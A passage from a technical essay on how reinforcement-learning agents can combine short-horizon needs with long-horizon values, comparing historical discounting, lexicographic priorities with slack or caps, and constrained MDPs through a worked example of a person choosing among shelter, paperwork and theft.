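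The more important question is probably what the low discount factor on needs is supposed to mean. It could mean that hunger ten days from now matters very little, in which case an agent that neglects it on the tenth day is behaving correctly. Or it could mean only that hunger directs attention to the near future. In that case freezing is a mistake, because the person will be just as hungry in ten days as they are now. Armstrong's list of short-term rewards includes needs of both kinds. An addict might be glad to plan without regard to future drug cravings, but everyone has to keep planning for food. A delivery robot is in less danger, because its value signal also gives it a reason to recharge.

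Armstrong's next option is to give both rewards the same discount factor. The person is then consistent, but the short-term reward has far more influence over long-term plans. In Pitis's example, a lifetime of play is worth 5 at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 1 at 0.5. The agent plays forever at *any* shared discount factor, because play is worth 0.5 every day and work is worth only 0.3. It stops procrastinating only because it no longer intends to work. The designer could cut the weight on play to a fifth, so that a lifetime of play is worth 1 again, but then the agent never plays.

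The remaining option is to observe how the person typically behaves and design a consistent reward that leads to roughly the same behaviour with less waste. How closely to copy the behaviour depends on the person's view of it. Someone who sees their indulgences as harmless quirks would keep them at about the present level, while someone who sees them as sins would rather freeze the reward and let them disappear. Armstrong doesn't give a procedure for this. The approach also fails for Pitis's agent, which typically plays every day. It looks more promising for a person who already eats regularly and keeps most appointments, because their behaviour contains a workable balance to copy.

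### Which day's preferences should count?

Pitis acknowledges a drawback to his solution. If the agent is dynamically consistent, its preferences on the first day determine everything that follows, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. He argues against accepting this over long periods, because preferences change and people shouldn't be stuck with those of their ancestors.

Treating every day equally doesn't work either. The best unchanging policy in his example is to work every day, which gives each day a return of 3.00. Playing on the first day instead raises that day's return to 3.20 without lowering any later day's return. An agent that must treat every day equally has to reject this improvement.

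One compromise is to commit for a limited period and then start again with fresh weights. In the example, the agent would play once at the start of each period and work for the rest of it. Pitis prefers a smoother version that he calls *historical discounting*, in which the agent gradually forgets its old weights. At each step it updates the number y that it keeps for each signal:

new y = η × (old y × γ / γ_Σ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

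Here γ is the signal's own discount factor, and the fresh weight is what the agent would give the signal if it started planning today. The parameter η (eta), between 0 and 1, sets how much the old plan still counts. At η = 0 the agent makes a new plan every day, and at η = 1 it keeps the first day's plan forever.

To test the idea, Pitis changes the example so that, over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops caring about ordinary play and starts to care about occasional play. Occasional play has a discount factor of 0.9 and brings a reward of 0.5 only if the agent hasn't played recently. The right-hand column shows what each result is worth by the agent's first-day standards.

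| η | What the agent does | Return for the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
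| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the return measured from the first day is only 3 per cent below its maximum, because this measure discounts the distant days on which the agent will play. The agent takes 14 steps to act on its new preference at η = 0.9 and 50 steps at η = 0.98. So choosing η largely means choosing how long the agent keeps following an old plan after its preference changes.

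Another advantage for an agent with needs, which Pitis doesn't discuss, is that the weight on needs no longer shrinks to zero. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, γ_Σ = 0.9 and η = 0.8, it levels off at 0.36 while the weight on values stays at 1. In the original work and play example, this agent plays for two days and then works. In the running example, it keeps filing papers and queueing for a bed every evening. This is better than either extreme, but urgency still lacks the fixed ceiling needed to prevent theft, so with a weight of 0.36 the agent steals once urgency rises about thirtyfold.

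How to set the aggregate discount factor γ_Σ remains open. Pitis suggests using the highest of the individual discount factors, or choosing γ_Σ so that the weights always add up to 1, but he considers this an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work. If the weights only shrink, γ_Σ doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it scales both weights equally. It does affect them under historical discounting, because the agent mixes in fresh weights of a fixed size. At η = 0.65, the agent in the original example plays for three days and then works if γ_Σ is 0.9, but plays forever if γ_Σ is 1. Pitis also wonders whether one discount factor might be objectively correct for all signals. That would remove the problem, but it would overrule the preferences the agent started with.

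Gan and colleagues treat each time step as a separate player in a game. Each player has its own discount factor and chooses its action knowing what later players will do. The model has a single reward, but the idea carries over to two signals. There is always a stable set of choices, where no player could do better by changing its own action, but finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

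If each day's choice ignores the past, the only stable outcome in Pitis's example is to play forever, because play leads by 0.2 whatever happens later. An agent that remembers its past choices can instead follow a rule of working every day until it first lapses, then playing forever. Before any lapse, working is then worth 3.00 and playing is worth 1.00, so the agent works without any change to its weights. But the threat of playing forever is weak, because after a lapse the agent would do better to go back to working. If it expects to do that, playing today is worth 3.20 again.

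## What happens when one signal has strict priority?

Under a lexicographic rule, the lower-ranked signal decides only between actions that are exactly equal on the higher-ranked one. Dictionaries order words the same way, which is where the name comes from: the second letter matters only when the first letters match. An agent that puts values first takes two steps:

1. Keep only the actions with the highest Q_l.
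2. Among those, take the action with the highest Q_s.

In the running example, this agent goes to the registration appointment, which has the highest Q_l (9). An agent that puts needs first chooses theft, which has the highest Q_s (12). No two actions tie on either signal, so the lower-ranked signal doesn't affect either choice.

An agent that puts values first won't steal here, however cold the night, because urgency multiplies the numbers in the needs column, which the agent ignores in its first step. This removes the main fault of the weighted sum, but the person spends the night outside for the sake of one point on values. Filing the papers and then queueing would have raised their need return from 1 to 6.

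Strict priority also ends the procrastination in the work-and-play example. The agent works every day if values come first and plays every day if needs come first. In either case, it keeps the same plan from one day to the next.

However, the priority protects only the total on the value signal, not each value separately. If the theft also brought later benefits worth 30 on that signal, its Q_l would rise from −20 to 10, and the agent would steal because theft would then score higher on the value signal.

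### Exact ties are rare

Suppose two shelters serve the person's values equally well, with a true Q_l of 5 each, and only one is heated. The need signal should determine the choice. But a learning agent has only estimates of Q_l, and if these are 5.02 for the cold shelter and 4.97 for the heated one, it chooses the cold one, because strict priority treats a gap of 0.05 the same as a gap of 50. More training narrows the gap but seldom closes it completely, so in practice estimation errors determine the choice and the agent ignores the need signal.

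Perfect estimates would not help much, because discounting also breaks ties. At γ_l = 0.99, a reward of 10 is worth 9.04 if it arrives in ten steps and 8.95 if it arrives in eleven. An agent that gives long-term values strict priority would therefore skip a meal even if getting it only delayed that reward by one step.

### Allowing some slack

The usual remedy is to keep every action whose score on the first signal is within some margin of the best score. This margin is called the *slack*, δ (delta). With values first, the running example works out as follows.

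| Slack on values | Actions that remain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Appointment | Attend the registration appointment |
| 1 to just under 7 | Appointment, filing | File the papers, then queue for a bed |
| 7 to just under 29 | Appointment, filing, bed | Take a bed now |
| 29 or more | All four | Steal |

Theft becomes possible only at a slack of 29, however urgent the need. If a designer sets the slack at 7, the person gets a bed on an ordinary night and doesn't steal on a terrible one, whereas the weighted sum couldn't produce both results.

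Slack can also select compromises that no fixed weight would, such as filing and then queueing in the earlier variant where doing so returns 5 on each signal. Any slack from 4 to just under 7 selects that sequence.

When needs have priority, the same four choices appear in reverse order as the slack grows. The agent steals if the slack is below 2, then switches to taking the bed at 2, filing the papers at 6 and attending the appointment at 11. But here urgency matters again, because it widens the gaps between the need returns. If urgency doubles, the need return for theft exceeds that for the bed by 4 instead of 2, so a slack of 2 no longer prevents theft. Setting the slack as a percentage of the best need return avoids this, because the percentage gaps stay the same when all the need returns grow by the same factor.

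Slack has two odd properties. First, the agent will use up all of it for any gain in need return, however small. With a slack of 1, it would give up a point on values to raise its need return from 1 to 1.01. Second, the agent's choice can depend on an option that it doesn't take. With a slack of 6, the agent files the papers, because the bed's Q_l of 2 is more than 6 below the appointment's 9. If the registration office then closes, the best remaining Q_l is 8, which brings the bed within the slack, and the agent takes the bed instead.

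A tolerance of this kind is still the natural way to describe some tasks. In Abel and colleagues' example with three acceptable policies, an ordinary reward is enough if those policies only have to be close to the best and better than the unacceptable one.

### Small losses add up

A slack of δ limits what the agent gives up in one choice, but the agent chooses again at every step. Suppose it departs once from the best policy for its values and then returns to it. This loses at most δ. A second departure, one step later, also loses at most δ, which today counts as γ_l × δ. If it departs at every step, the total loss can reach

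δ + γ_l δ + γ_l² δ + … = δ / (1 − γ_l)

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves this bound and shows that it can't be improved. Its example has one state and two actions, one that always earns δ and one that earns nothing.

The work and play example has the same form. On the value signal, working every day is worth 3.0, while playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. With a slack of 0.3, both actions remain, and the agent chooses play because it scores higher on the need signal. The figures are the same the next day, so the agent plays again. It never earns anything on the value signal and loses the full 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.0. The slack makes the agent procrastinate again, and better prediction again doesn't prevent it.

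The possible loss grows with the horizon. A slack of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 2 at a discount factor of 0.5, up to 10 at 0.9 and up to 100 at 0.99. Allowing slack is therefore much safer on a short-term need signal than on a long-term value signal.

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) derive the slack allowed at each step from the total. If the agent may lose at most δ overall, it may lose (1 − γ)δ at each step. For a total of 0.3 in the work and play example, that is 0.03 per step, and the agent works every day. This guarantees that the total loss stays within δ, but it also rules out some behavior that would meet the same limit. Playing once and then working would lose only 0.3 in total, but the agent can't do it because the whole loss would fall on one day and exceed the limit for that step. Wray and colleagues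 describe their formula as a worst-case guarantee that a designer can relax in practice. The agent could instead track how much slack it has left. It could then play once and work from the next day on, but its state would need an extra number, as with Pitis's shrinking weights.

A learning agent also relies on the slack to absorb errors in its estimates, so that it can recognise a tie. But at γ_l = 0.99, a total allowance of 1 leaves 0.01 per step, which may well be smaller than those errors. For a long enough horizon, no slack may be both large enough to absorb the errors and small enough to be safe.

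### Capping the first signal

An older method creates exact ties. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) were interested in problems with several equally good solutions, where a second criterion could choose among them. They illustrated the method with a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other. It doesn't want to lose either, so it stays where it is and starves.

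Their compromise is for the donkey to eat enough to stay alive while losing as few plates as possible. The agent caps its expected return from food at the amount it needs for survival. Every policy that provides at least this amount then has the same food score, so the agent chooses the one with the fewest stolen plates.

In the running example, a cap on the need return works like this, with needs first.

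| Cap on needs | Actions that tie for best | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | Attend the registration appointment |
| Above 1, up to 6 | Filing, bed, theft | File the papers, then queue for a bed |
| Above 6, up to 10 | Bed, theft | Take a bed now |
| Above 10, up to 12 | Theft | Steal |

A cap is an absolute level, whereas slack is relative to the best available action. The cap fits needs better because needs stop motivating once they are satisfied. The agent doesn't steal as long as some honest option reaches the cap. But if the cap is 10 and the shelters are full, only theft reaches it, so the agent steals.

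Gábor and colleagues apply the cap at every step of the calculation and not just once to the total. Suppose a policy leads with equal chances to a future worth 20 in food or to one worth nothing, and the agent needs 6. The average is 10, which looks sufficient. With the cap applied first, the good future counts as 6, the average drops to about 3, and the policy fails. The estimate can never make a policy look more sufficient than it is, but it can reject policies that do meet the original requirement, and Gábor and colleagues accept that the best solution may be lost as a result. For needs the stricter version is arguably the better one, since a feast in one future doesn't feed the person who starves in the other. (They revised the paper in 2004, after a reader found a problem with how they had converted the original requirement.)

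The convergence proof takes the signals in order. The first signal's estimates converge first because they don't depend on the second signal. The list of best actions then stops changing, and the second signal's estimates converge for that list. The standard proof, which handles everything at once, doesn't work here because a tiny change in the first signal's estimates can cause a jump in the second's. If the Q_l of filing the papers rose from 8.99 to 9.01, an agent that put values first would switch from the appointment to filing, and its need return would jump from 1 to 6. The proof seems to hold when the cap makes actions exactly equal. Without a cap, two estimates can approach the same number without ever becoming equal, so the list may never include both actions.

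The donkey has one discount factor for both food and plates. Separate discount factors should also work, because the proof only requires that each signal's estimates depend on that signal's own future. Gábor and colleagues support their algorithms with preliminary computer experiments. Later work, such as *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has continued to use thresholds.

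### Priorities that depend on the situation

A fixed order can be too rigid even with slack, so Wray and colleagues let the order change with the agent's state. In their example, a planner chooses routes for a car that can steer itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner gives priority to those roads, with no slack. If the driver is alert, it gives priority to minimising travel time, perhaps with some slack so that the route can include more of those roads.

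The method divides the states into groups, each with its own order, and then works as follows:

1. Take one group of states and hold the estimates for all the others fixed.
2. Calculate the best achievable return on the group's first signal.
3. Drop every action that falls short of the best by more than the per-step slack.
4. Repeat the last two steps for the next signal, using only the actions that are left.
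5. Move on to the next group, and keep going round until the estimates stop changing.

This is a planning method, so the designer has to supply the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Wray and colleagues tested it on a semi-autonomous driving benchmark. They use a single discount factor, but the calculation treats one signal at a time, so it could probably use two discount factors, with each signal's per-step slack based on its own γ.

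The agent could put values first while it is reasonably well and needs first when its life is in danger. Maslow's man who starves for six months and then takes his job back behaves roughly like this. The switch alone isn't enough, because in the running example, an agent that changes to needs first with no slack will steal even if a bed would have kept the person alive.

The convergence proof also fits this use badly. It assumes that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. This is plausible when one group contains the destination and the others only lead to it. But a person moves between hungry and fed every day. What they should do when hungry depends on what they will do once fed, and vice versa, so neither group can settle first.

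Wray and colleagues also prove that the final policy is an equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a player, meaning that no group gains by changing its own actions. This result follows almost directly from how they define the payoffs. They cap each player's payoff at the level that the slack already guarantees, so any policy within the slack gets the highest possible payoff.

Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* extends the model to agents that can't fully observe their state, which would include an agent that has to guess how hungry it is.

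### Learning the priorities from experience

Skalse and colleagues developed methods for agents that don't know the transition probabilities, and they give each signal its own discount factor. The simpler methods keep one estimate per signal. Except when it occasionally explores at random, the agent drops every action that falls short of the best on the first signal by more than a tolerance τ (tau), which acts as the slack. It then filters the remaining actions the same way on the second signal and picks at random from those left.

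In the Q-learning version, the agent updates the second signal's estimate using the best next action among only those the first signal allows. The estimate therefore accounts for which signal will control later choices, which the estimate of the agent that waited forever failed to do. In that example, with values first and a small tolerance, going right scores 1 on values, waiting scores 0.9 and going left scores 0, so the agent goes right at once.

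Skalse and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the best lexicographic policy under five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards have limits.
- All discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually ends the task.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' true returns on any signal.

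The last condition is hard to meet because, as Skalse and colleagues admit, a designer usually can't know the limit in advance. Read literally, it also excludes exact ties, because two tied actions differ by zero and no positive tolerance is smaller than zero. Without ties the second signal would never matter, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference.

A designer can shrink the tolerance to zero during training, but if it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the agent treats one of two tied actions as inferior and never corrects the error. Skalse and colleagues recommend shrinking it very slowly. They prove that, for any fixed tolerance τ, the agent falls short on each of the two top-ranked signals by at most τ/(1 − γ) in the long run. The guarantee doesn't extend to a third signal, which would matter to a designer who wanted to rank several needs or several values separately.

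Their other family trains a policy directly, without choosing actions from a table of estimates. The agent improves its policy on both signals at the same time, but the first has the fastest learning rate. The agent records the level it reaches on the first signal, and improves on the second with a penalty that grows whenever the first falls too far below that level. At any moment it is maximising a weighted sum of the signals, and the weights keep changing until they give the signals the right priorities.

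### What the experiments found

Skalse and colleagues compared three of their algorithms with three existing methods that limit a safety cost while maximising reward. They ran each algorithm ten times in each of three environments. Avoiding the cost was the first signal and earning reward was the second.

The first task was to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe zone. All three lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe behaviour. The one based on estimates also earned about as much reward as standard algorithms with no safety signal. The two that directly trained a policy avoided the safety penalty more aggressively and earned less reward.

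The second task was to reach a goal in a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time. The estimate-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. A possible reason is its tolerance, which was 5 per cent of the best expected return on the safety signal. If the safest action has an expected cost of almost zero, 5 per cent of that is almost zero too, so the agent can give up almost no safety to reach the goal and may stay away from it. The same could happen to a person if doing nothing is the safest option for their values. The two policy-based versions were about as safe as most of the other methods and earned the most reward.

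In the third task, driving a car through a busy junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the agent at least achieves its second objective when the first is too hard. This is less reassuring when the first objective is the agent's values and the second is its needs. If the agent can't learn which actions serve its values, all of them look about equally good by that measure, and its needs determine what it does. Strict priority then fails to protect the agent's values in the situations where they are hardest to judge.

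The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the three existing methods had to keep the cost below a set limit, while the lexicographic agents had to minimize it. None of the algorithms guarantees that an agent will respect the first signal during training, so an agent that learns by trial and error may have to steal before it learns that theft violates its values.

In a separate test on randomly generated problems, learning time grew more slowly than the number of signals. None of these experiments was about needs or the effects of giving the signals different horizons.

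### Giving up continuity

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms about preferences between gambles. Transitivity bans circular preferences, and independence bans reversals through mixing. Both bans are part of Pitis's coherence condition. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two gambles. *Continuity* requires that, for any three prospects ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

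A lexicographic agent violates continuity. Suppose the best prospect is a warm night, the middle one is a cold night that is equally good for the person's values, and the worst is a warm night that involves a serious betrayal of those values. A gamble between the best and worst prospects is better than the cold night if there is no chance of betrayal and worse if there is any, so no probability makes the two equal.

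*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. The theorem shows that preferences satisfying the three axioms other than continuity can always be represented by a list of numbers that the agent compares in order, moving to the next number only if the earlier ones are equal. So an agent that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms must be using a strict priority of some kind.

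Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that act over time. They also assume that past events don't change how the agent ranks its possible futures, and derive a return in which a matrix replaces the discount factor. For two signals, the matrix can hold γ_l for values and γ_s for needs. If both are below 1, a finite problem has a best policy that depends only on the present state, doesn't involve chance, and is the same wherever the agent starts.

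Strict priority is one way out of Pitis's impossibility result. An agent with strict priorities can be dynamically consistent, have a different discount factor for each signal and do without a memory of its past if it gives up continuity. This applies to exact priorities but not to priorities with slack, as the example of the agent that plays every day shows.

The simplest case they study has one outcome that is infinitely bad. Their "Safety First" axiom states that any chance of this outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. The agent then compares the probabilities of staying safe, and only if these are equal does it compare the returns it can expect while safe. In an example with four steps, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the path on the left is safer. From another starting point both directions are equally risky, and it goes right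 for the reward. (Their theorem about best policies doesn't directly cover this case, because it requires discount factors below 1, and the probability of staying safe has a factor of exactly 1.)

### What this means for small risks

A one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth −20 on the value signal lowers Q_l by about 0.00002, and an agent that puts values first would give up any amount of food or warmth to avoid it. This might be acceptable if such risks were rare, but almost everything a person does, including leaving the house to look for food, slightly changes the chance of lying, breaking a promise or hurting somebody. An agent that applied this priority strictly would spend its life reducing tiny risks to its values, and its needs would hardly ever affect its choices.

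Slack fixes this for a single decision. Suppose an action has a Q_l of 9 if all goes well and −20 if it leads to a theft, and the best alternative is certain to have a Q_l of 9. A slack of 1 then permits a theft risk of up to 1 in 29, or about 3.4 per cent. But if the agent accepts that risk every evening for 30 days, the chance of at least one theft is about 65 per cent, even though no single choice looks reckless.

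Shakerinava and colleagues consider lexicographic objectives appropriate only where the agent can't trade one objective for another, and they concede that such cases may be uncommon. They add that, in a known and fixed environment, a designer may be able to find a single ordinary reward that produces the same behavior. In the running example, a weighted sum with a need weight below 0.2 chooses the appointment, just as strict priority for values does. But as urgency rises, a weighted sum with a need weight of 0.1 switches to filing the papers at twice the usual urgency and to the bed at fifteen times, while the agent with strict priorities still chooses the appointment.

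## How can constraints stop needs from conflicting with values?

If values always take priority, the person in the running example stays outside on a cold night. Setting a minimum for the value signal would let them look for warmth once the signal reaches that level. Aguilera and colleagues may add a constraint under which agents address needs that don't conflict with values, and it could work this way. But "conflict" can mean at least three things, and each leads to different behaviour.

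### What counts as a conflict

An action might conflict with values when its Q_l falls below a fixed level, called the *floor*. The agent drops every action below the floor and takes the remaining action with the highest Q_s. A floor of 0 rules out only theft, so the person takes the bed. A floor of 5 also rules out taking the bed, so they file the papers and then queue.

Conflict could also be defined more strictly, so that an action conflicts with values whenever another available action would serve them better. Only the action with the highest Q_l passes this test, so the constraint gives values strict priority and the person goes to the registration appointment.

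A looser constraint might require the agent to meet the floor only on average. The agent could then fall below it on some evenings if it made up the difference on others.

| Meaning of "no conflict" | Floor | What the person does | Average need return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action reaches the floor | 0 | Takes the bed | 10 |
| Every action reaches the floor | 5 | Files the papers, then queues | 6 |
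| No other action is better for values | None | Attends the appointment | 1 |
| The average reaches the floor | 0 | Takes the bed on ten evenings in eleven and steals on the other | 10.2 |
| The average reaches the floor | 5 | Takes the bed on half the evenings and files on the others | 8 |

With a floor of 0 on the average values reward, the 20 points from ten nights in bed offset the 20 points lost to one theft. The agent can therefore meet the constraint exactly while stealing nearly three times a month. With a floor of 2 or more, the best mixture no longer includes theft, but that depends on the numbers in this example, so a designer couldn't count on it.

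Greater urgency doesn't change any of these choices, as with slack on values. Unlike slack, a fixed floor doesn't make the choice depend on an option the agent wasn't going to take. With a floor of 3, the agent chooses filing whether or not the appointment is available. But a floor can exclude every action, which slack never does.

Like strict priority, a floor on Q_l protects only the total, so it would allow a theft with large enough later benefits. To prevent this, a designer can add a separate signal that records only violations and limit that signal.

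### A price that the agent learns

The usual mathematical framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, describes it as an ordinary decision process with several reward functions, one of which the agent maximises while the others restrict its policy. Here the agent maximises its expected need return, provided its expected value return, measured from the start of the task, is at least some threshold c. This minimum applies on average, so the value return in a single run can fall below c.

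A common way to solve such problems is to put a price on values, called a *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ (lambda). The agent takes the action with the highest

Q_s + λ × Q_l

In the running example, filing the papers wins at any price between 2/3 and 5. At a lower price the agent takes the bed or steals, and at a higher one it goes to the appointment. This looks like a weighted sum, but the designer sets only the floor and the agent adjusts the price as it learns:

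λ ← λ + β × (c − Q_l of the current choice)

The weight on the values constraint rises when values fall short of the floor and drops when they exceed it, but it never goes below 0. β (beta) sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose the floor is 5, β is 0.1 and the weight on values starts at 0. With no weight on values, the agent steals on the first evening. Stealing has a Q_l of −20, which is 25 below the floor, so the weight rises to 2.5. The agent then files papers for seven evenings. Filing has a Q_l of 8, which is 3 above the floor, so the weight falls by 0.3 each time until it reaches 0.4. At that weight the agent takes the bed, whose Q_l is 3 below the floor, and the weight rises to 0.7. From then on the agent alternates between filing and the bed.

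Any weight on values between 2/3 and 5 would make the agent file every evening, but the learning rule doesn't keep the weight in that range. When filing earns more values reward than the floor requires, the rule lowers the weight. A designer who wants filing every evening could set the floor at exactly 8 or apply it to each action separately. They should also start with a high weight, so that the agent doesn't have to steal to learn that theft is heavily penalized.

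A learned weight handles lasting changes in urgency much better than a fixed one. If needs become twice as urgent, the weight at which the bed and filing tie doubles to 4/3, and the learning rule raises the learned weight to match. But this takes time, so an agent whose weight is still 0.7 will steal on the first evening of a cold spell that makes its needs more than 7.7 times as urgent.

### When the best policy is a gamble

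Suppose the agent has three other options. Option A returns 10 on needs and 0 on values, B returns 0 on needs and 10 on values, and C returns 4 on each. The floor on values is 4.

No weighted sum selects C. With equal weights of 1, C scores 8 while A and B score 10, and shifting the weights towards either signal gives A or B a larger lead. A floor on each action's values score does select C, because A falls below the floor and B does nothing for needs. If the floor applies only to the average score, the agent chooses at random, taking A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. This averages 6 on needs and exactly 4 on values, so it beats C on needs and equals it on values, but the agent does nothing for its values 60 per cent of the time.

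Even with the right λ worked out in advance, an ordinary learning agent given the combined reward may not find the right mixture of actions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls relying on a fixed λ in this way the scalarisation fallacy. In the example, the right λ is 1, where A and B both score 10. The agent then does equally well by always choosing A, which breaks the constraint, or always choosing B, which neglects its needs, so it has no reason to find the 60/40 mixture.

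The agent therefore has to keep adjusting the price. According to the post, the price should adapt faster than the policy, but nearly all published methods of this type do the opposite. In the post's simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, a slowly adapting price left the policy swinging between its two extremes, much as the person above alternated between filing and the bed. Stopping training would leave the agent at whichever extreme it had reached. When the price adapted quickly, the policy did settle, though slowly and with a good deal of wobbling. The post's author had not seen a complete proof that the method works.

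Constraining an average also lets an agent offset harm in one situation with good behaviour in another that never happened. The post describes an agent that starts on either the left or the right. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on both the main and constrained signals. On the left it can stay and earn 0, or move right and earn 1 on the main signal and −1 on the constrained one. Only the first reward counts, and the constrained reward must average at least 0. An agent that always starts on the left must therefore never move. If it is equally likely to start on either side, it may *always* move when it starts on the left, because the 1 it would have earned on the right offsets the −1. It then satisfies the constraint even though its constrained reward is below 0 every time it starts on the left.

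How much randomised decisions matter depends on what the agent is for. In a simulated population, it may be realistic for 60 per cent of people to choose A and 40 per cent to choose B. An assistant that chose at random whether to recommend a bed or a form would be hard to defend. The post points out that randomised decisions are a problem for accountability and explanation in areas such as autonomous driving.

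The agent doesn't need much randomness. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, with a single discount factor, some best policy requires at most one additional action for each constraint. With one floor, the agent therefore has to choose at random in at most one state, between two actions. It might have to choose at random again each time it returns to that state, but *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that this isn't necessary if the agent can take account of the time. The number of constraints then limits randomisation over the agent's whole life, so one floor requires at most one random choice.

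### Why two discount factors complicate the calculation

When both signals have the same discount factor, a designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve the problem by *linear programming*, a fast standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the shares of its discounted time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Every expected return is a weighted sum of these shares, so the floor is another limit. Further equations ensure that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, after allowing for discounting and for where it starts. The designer obtains the policy by dividing each action's share in a state by the total share for that state.

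With two discount factors, the same behaviour produces two sets of shares. In the work and play example, suppose the agent plays on the first day and works from then on. Play takes up 50 per cent of its time at γ = 0.5 but only 10 per cent at γ = 0.9. A designer could write equations for both sets, but the equations wouldn't force the two sets to describe the same behaviour. The program could report a return of 1.00 from playing every day together with a return of 3.00 from working every day. The agent that waited forever made the same mistake when it counted on two futures at once. Making the two sets match requires comparing ratios of shares, which a linear program can't express.

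The work and play example also shows how much the kind of policy matters. Suppose the agent maximises its return from play on condition that its return from work, measured from the first day, is at least 2. Working every day returns 3, so the agent can give up 1 unit of return from work. The table gives the best policy of each kind, calculated from the example's figures.

| Kind of policy | What the agent does | Return from play |
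|---|---|---|
| Can use the date and chance | Plays for three days, plays on the fourth with probability 0.86, then always works | 0.93 |
| Can use the date but not chance | Plays for three days, works for two, plays on the sixth, then works until day 34 | 0.89 |
| Same rule every day, with chance | Plays on a random third of days | 0.33 |
| Same rule every day, without chance | Always works | 0 |

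If both discount factors were 0.9, playing on a random third of days would be as good as any other policy. With different factors, this policy loses almost two thirds of the possible return, because a day of play is worth most when it comes early.

The best policy in the table has the form that *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* establishes in general. If any policy meets the constraints, some best policy eventually follows a fixed, deterministic rule, and before then it makes no more random choices than there are constraints. The paper also gives a linear program for finding approximate solutions. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* covers the case closest to needs and values, where an agent minimises one discounted cost while a constraint limits another with a different discount factor, and gives an algorithm for computing a best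 policy. Feinberg and Shwartz mention manufacturing as an application, where different costs fall at unrelated rates as production methods improve.

For an agent with lasting needs, the best policy uses up the whole allowance of play in the first few days and then always works. If play were food, the agent would eat for three or four days and never again. Reversing the rule, so that the agent maximises its value return subject to a floor on its need return, doesn't help. The agent can meet the floor in the first few days, because later meals hardly count towards the return. A floor measured only from the first day therefore can't ensure that a recurring need continues to be met.

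Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, instead considered only policies that use the same rule at every step and never choose at random. They searched for these policies with a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such an unknown can be 1 if the agent takes a given action in a given state and 0 if it doesn't. Applying the same unknowns to both sets of shares forces them to describe the same behaviour. The resulting policies are easy to explain and check, but they can be much worse than policies without these restrictions. In the work and play example, the only such policy that meets the floor never plays. The loss may be smaller in problems with more states, because the agent can behave differently in each one.

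Learning λ has the same problem. At any given λ, an agent with two discount factors maximises a weighted sum of the two returns, so it can procrastinate. If it recalculates its plan every day in the work and play example, it always plays when λ is below 5/3 and always works when λ is above 5/3, and neither gives a work return of 2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* lists as an open question whether its method of updating λ quickly can be extended to several discount factors.

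### Filters and budgets

A designer who doesn't want the floor to hold only on average can apply it at every step by filtering the agent's actions. Good evenings then can't offset bad ones, and the filter doesn't weaken over time.

But the filter's result depends on what the agent expects to do later. With the same floor of 2 on work, if the agent always expects to start working tomorrow, the filter lets it play every day, so it never works, just as with slack. If it expects to play every day, its work return is 0 after playing and 0.3 after working, so the filter removes both actions. Neither always working nor always playing is therefore consistent with the agent's own predictions.

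The solution is to include the remaining obligation in the state. If the agent must still earn a return of c, and today brings a value reward of r_l, then from tomorrow on it must earn

new c = (c − r_l) / γ_l

| Day | Work return still required | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | Play | Leaves 2.22 to earn |
| 2 | 2.22 | Play | Leaves 2.47 |
| 3 | 2.47 | Play | Leaves 2.74 |
| 4 | 2.74 | Work | Playing would leave 3.05, but the maximum is 3.00 |
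| 5 | 2.71 | Work | Playing would leave 3.02 |
| 6 | 2.68 | Play | Leaves 2.98 |

The agent can't procrastinate forever, since each day of play raises the amount it still has to earn. It also doesn't need to choose at random.

The table also shows that two days of work reduce the obligation enough to allow another day of play. That is harmless for work, but if the signal measured honesty, the agent could build up credit by telling the truth and then use it to lie. A fixed budget for violations prevents this, because every violation uses some of it and good behaviour never replenishes it. If the budget is smaller than the amount a single theft would use, the agent can't steal, however cold the night is. A limit on average violations would still permit a small probability of theft.

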